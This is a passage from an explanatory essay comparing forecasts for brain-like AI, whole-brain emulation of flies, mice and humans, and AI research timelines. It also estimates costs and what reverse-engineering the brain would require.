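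Byrnes also expects little warning from the research itself. Once the new approach does anything that looks like a step towards human-level AI, he thinks superintelligence will take zero to 30 more person-years of work and zero to two calendar years. The forecasting scenario *AI 2027* allows for millions of person-years of work between the same two points.

Byrnes gives such a small number because of how he thinks the two kinds of AI learn. Language models became useful early because they imitate human writing. A brain-like system would start from nothing and have to work things out, much as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself. Byrnes thinks most of the difficulty is in getting such a system to use language and do original work. After that, more training and faster chips would make it more capable than people. It would also attract little interest until it could do something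 language models couldn't. If researchers got stuck on a detail, they could look for the brain's solution in about 100,000 existing neuroscience papers.

He estimates that the new approach will arrive "probably 5 to 25 years" from 2025, but stresses that nobody knows. He expects the process that begins with its arrival to last two years at most. The wide range for when it will start follows directly from his view of the bottleneck.

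A commenter on the post argued that a weaker version of the algorithm would come first. Researchers would probably get it working on a huge cluster, with perhaps 1,000 times the computing a brain uses, long before anyone could run it on a graphics card. They would also combine it with language models and train it on human text to make it useful sooner. By the time a superintelligence could fit on one graphics card, a much larger system would have been automating AI research for more than a year.

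The commenter also denied that a simple core implies quick progress. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, but engineers needed years to develop it into today's systems. Go programs took years to advance from amateur to champion level. The commenter estimated from AlphaZero's training record that reaching strongly superhuman play takes 30 to 300 times as much computation as reaching the level of a skilled human.

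How long that takes depends on how much hardware the first version needs. If it runs on one graphics card, as Byrnes expects, a company can buy 300 cards the same week. If it already fills the largest cluster in the world and computing power grows fivefold a year, a 30-fold increase takes about two years and a 300-fold increase about three and a half. So the disagreement about speed is largely about how efficient the first working version would be. We know from the brain that an efficient version is possible, but not whether the first one would be efficient, because evolution's first attempts may have been very wasteful.

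Byrnes imagined someone objecting that if such a valuable algorithm existed, companies would already have found it. He replied that nobody had proved the Riemann hypothesis either, despite a million-dollar prize, though the proof might turn out to be elegant. A mathematician working with Claude has since proved it, 167 years after it was posed. The example still shows that a valuable result can stay hidden for a long time. But Byrnes also expected language models to remain research tools in the same category as search engines, and to struggle to go beyond existing human knowledge. The proof is evidence against both expectations, and it makes it more likely that language models will help find any missing algorithm.

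Byrnes asked whether an AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of yearly revenue with no human help. No AI has done that, and he could reply that mathematics was never his test. His argument therefore has not been refuted, but it depends on language models stalling somewhere between proving famous theorems and running a company.

### Brain emulation and AI on one calendar

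Schons thinks an accurate model of a small brain, such as a fruit fly's or a larval zebrafish's, could be ready in three to eight years if funders spent about $100 million. If that works, he expects a first convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these figures optimistic. The costs could easily be ten times higher, and the work could take ten years longer for the mouse and 20 to 50 years longer for the human. The first human emulation would be generic, because researchers would have to combine data from many brains.

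A new method could make such forecasts too pessimistic. Marblestone told Patel that the first human genome cost roughly $3 billion. The price then fell about a million-fold in ten years, he said, after companies learned to read huge numbers of DNA fragments in parallel. He hopes for a similar fall in the cost of mapping brains. But Schons's forecast also depends on recording neural activity and learning how synapses change, and cheaper maps would not provide either.

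Forecast timelines for AI are now much shorter. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, revises its estimates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI to write software.

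The group first extrapolated from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe "huge weaknesses" in this method because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. They subtract 1 from the speed-up, estimate how often the remainder doubles, and extend the trend, which requires no facts about the brain. For instance, if programmers worked 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder would be 0.5, and three doublings would bring the speed-up to 5.

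In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. They calculate that AI's contribution puts progress five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. All of them now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. With such a system, a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human ones without AI. Three months earlier, Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the group, had put even odds on one arriving before 2029.

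Others expect a longer wait. In a debate that Patel hosted the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave 2040 as his median date for full automation. He also gave about a 20% chance that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert.

| Milestone | Forecaster | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project | likely 2027 |
| Emulation of a fly or larval fish | Schons | 2029–2034 |
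| Brain-like AI beyond human level | Byrnes | 2030–2050 |
| Emulation of a mouse | Schons | 2030s, perhaps 2040s |
| Full automation | Erdil | median 2040 |
| Emulation of a human | Schons | late 2040s, perhaps 2060s–2090s |

The table compares different milestones, so it is only a rough guide, but even Erdil's median comes several years before Schons's optimistic date for emulating a human brain. A forecaster who expects emulation to arrive first would have to think that AI will stall for decades, that brain research will go far better than Schons expects, or some of each.

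The first emulations would also be too expensive to replace workers. Holding the state of every synapse in memory, including the values that change with learning, would take roughly 20,000 H100 chips. At $2 an hour per chip, one emulated person working at about human speed would cost $40,000 an hour.

### Whether brain research could bring human-level AI forward

Researchers could learn something useful from the brain without emulating a human, so the dates for the mouse may be more relevant. Marblestone admits that even a mouse connectome would matter little if AI develops as *AI 2027* describes, though it might "slightly tweak" certain things. But when he spoke to Patel, he expected a timeline closer to ten years, and in that case he thinks connectomes could make a real difference. He would map a whole mouse brain, the human steering subsystem, and the brains of several mammals with different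 social instincts, so researchers could compare their reward systems. He puts the cost at hundreds of millions to a few billion dollars.

He based the ten years on a hunch rather than a calculation. Language models look "weirdly different" to him from what he knows about brains. He said he would have been more confident that the field was on the right path if systems like AlphaZero had produced the abilities of GPT-5. He made no strong claim that language models would fail. His hunch deserves some weight because he has worked in both fields, but he had it before most of the advances of 2026.

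Brain data could also help AI without a map of the brain. An image-recognition network normally learns from labels such as "cat" and "dog". Marblestone described also training it to predict the brain activity of a person looking at the same picture. This might lead the network to represent cats and dogs as people do, and to make fewer strange mistakes. The obstacle is the supply of data, because brain recordings cost much more than labelled pictures.

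According to a rough estimate from 2026, which its author worked out with help from Claude, spending $100 million on brain emulation would shift AI timelines by about one day. The calculation multiplies the share of AI progress that comes from neuroscience by the share of a year's relevant neuroscience that $100 million would buy, given total spending of $1–2 billion a year.

| | Low | Central | High |
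|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's share of AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
| Share of a year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Time gained | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

The first fraction matters most and is the hardest to defend. The author sorted the main innovations in deep learning by how much they drew on neuroscience and found that only two, the idea of the neural network and convolutional networks, drew on it heavily. That suggests a contribution of up to 20% over the whole history of the field, about 5% over the past 15 years and almost nothing in the past five. Spending also suggests a small contribution. Companies spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research and development, against $2–4 billion for the neuroscience of how brains compute. If neuroscience were contributing much more than its roughly 2% share of spending, the companies would be missing an enormous opportunity.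 They might be, since firms tend to neglect research that is slow to turn a profit or that their rivals could use for free.

The average of one day also combines very different outcomes. The author's single most likely value for neuroscience's contribution is zero, and the average comes from less likely cases in which it helps. Suppose, for example, that brain research has a 20% chance per decade of a breakthrough that supplies a missing idea and brings human-level AI forward by five years. A $100 million project that does 7% of one year's research would have about one chance in 700 of being responsible for that breakthrough. The project would bring human-level AI forward by two and a half days on average, but its actual effect would be either five years or nothing.

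It is also unclear whether money spent on emulation would help AI as much as money spent on other neuroscience. It could help more if a connectome answers many questions at once, or less if most of the money is spent on imaging details that engineers never need. None of these adjustments brings the result near Kurzweil's expectation that the brain would be a critical source of AI's algorithms. To share that expectation, one has to believe both that today's methods will stall and that the brain is the quickest place to find what they lack.

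### If AI gets there first

Advanced AI may come first and then finish the work of reverse-engineering the brain, which is the opposite of the order Kurzweil expected. AI already traces neurons, and better systems could take over proofreading, model fitting and the design of experiments. The laboratory work would remain, and Schons doubts that AI will speed it up as dramatically as software, because it has dozens of interdependent steps and many of them are limited by how fast chemical and physical processes run. The work also requires skills that take years to learn at the bench, expensive equipment, and human brain tissue, which raises ethical questions.

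If a superintelligent AI appeared tomorrow and set out to emulate a human brain, it would probably still have to slice one up. Light microscopes can follow individual cells only about a millimetre deep in living tissue, and brain scanners that reach deeper blur thousands of cells together. With expansion microscopy, laboratories would cut the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre. Each block would need four or five days of setting, swelling, staining and imaging, mostly waiting for reactions to finish. Processing every block within a year would take around 16,000 microscopes of a faster type than those used now, and well over a thousand workers or the equivalent in robots. Four times as many microscopes could finish in three months, but the chemistry would still take several weeks.

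The AI would also need the rules by which synapses change. It could look for them by growing neurons in dishes, stimulating them and examining the molecules inside. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and even a very intelligent experimenter couldn't shorten that. A million such measurements might cost $100 million and a hundred million of them $5–10 billion, and nobody knows how many it would take. The AI could instead simulate the chemistry of a synapse molecule by molecule. With current methods this costs at least 1,000 times as much per measurement, but better algorithms could reduce the cost.

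Finally, the superintelligence would have to test everything on a mouse, because scanning destroys the brain and any essential molecule the scan missed could not be recorded later. The steps that must be done in sequence add up to about six months if everything works the first time, and more likely over a year. That is far sooner than Schons's forecast of the late 2040s, mainly because he assumes that AI will help human scientists, whereas this calculation assumes that a superintelligence runs the whole project with billions of dollars to spend.

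Extracting the brain's learning algorithm could be quicker than copying a brain. An AI that read all of neuroscience might find the algorithm in published results, as Byrnes expects researchers to do once they have the right outline. If the existing data are insufficient, it would have to wait for new experiments. Either way, human-level AI would already have been built without this discovery, though the discovery might make later systems much cheaper to train.
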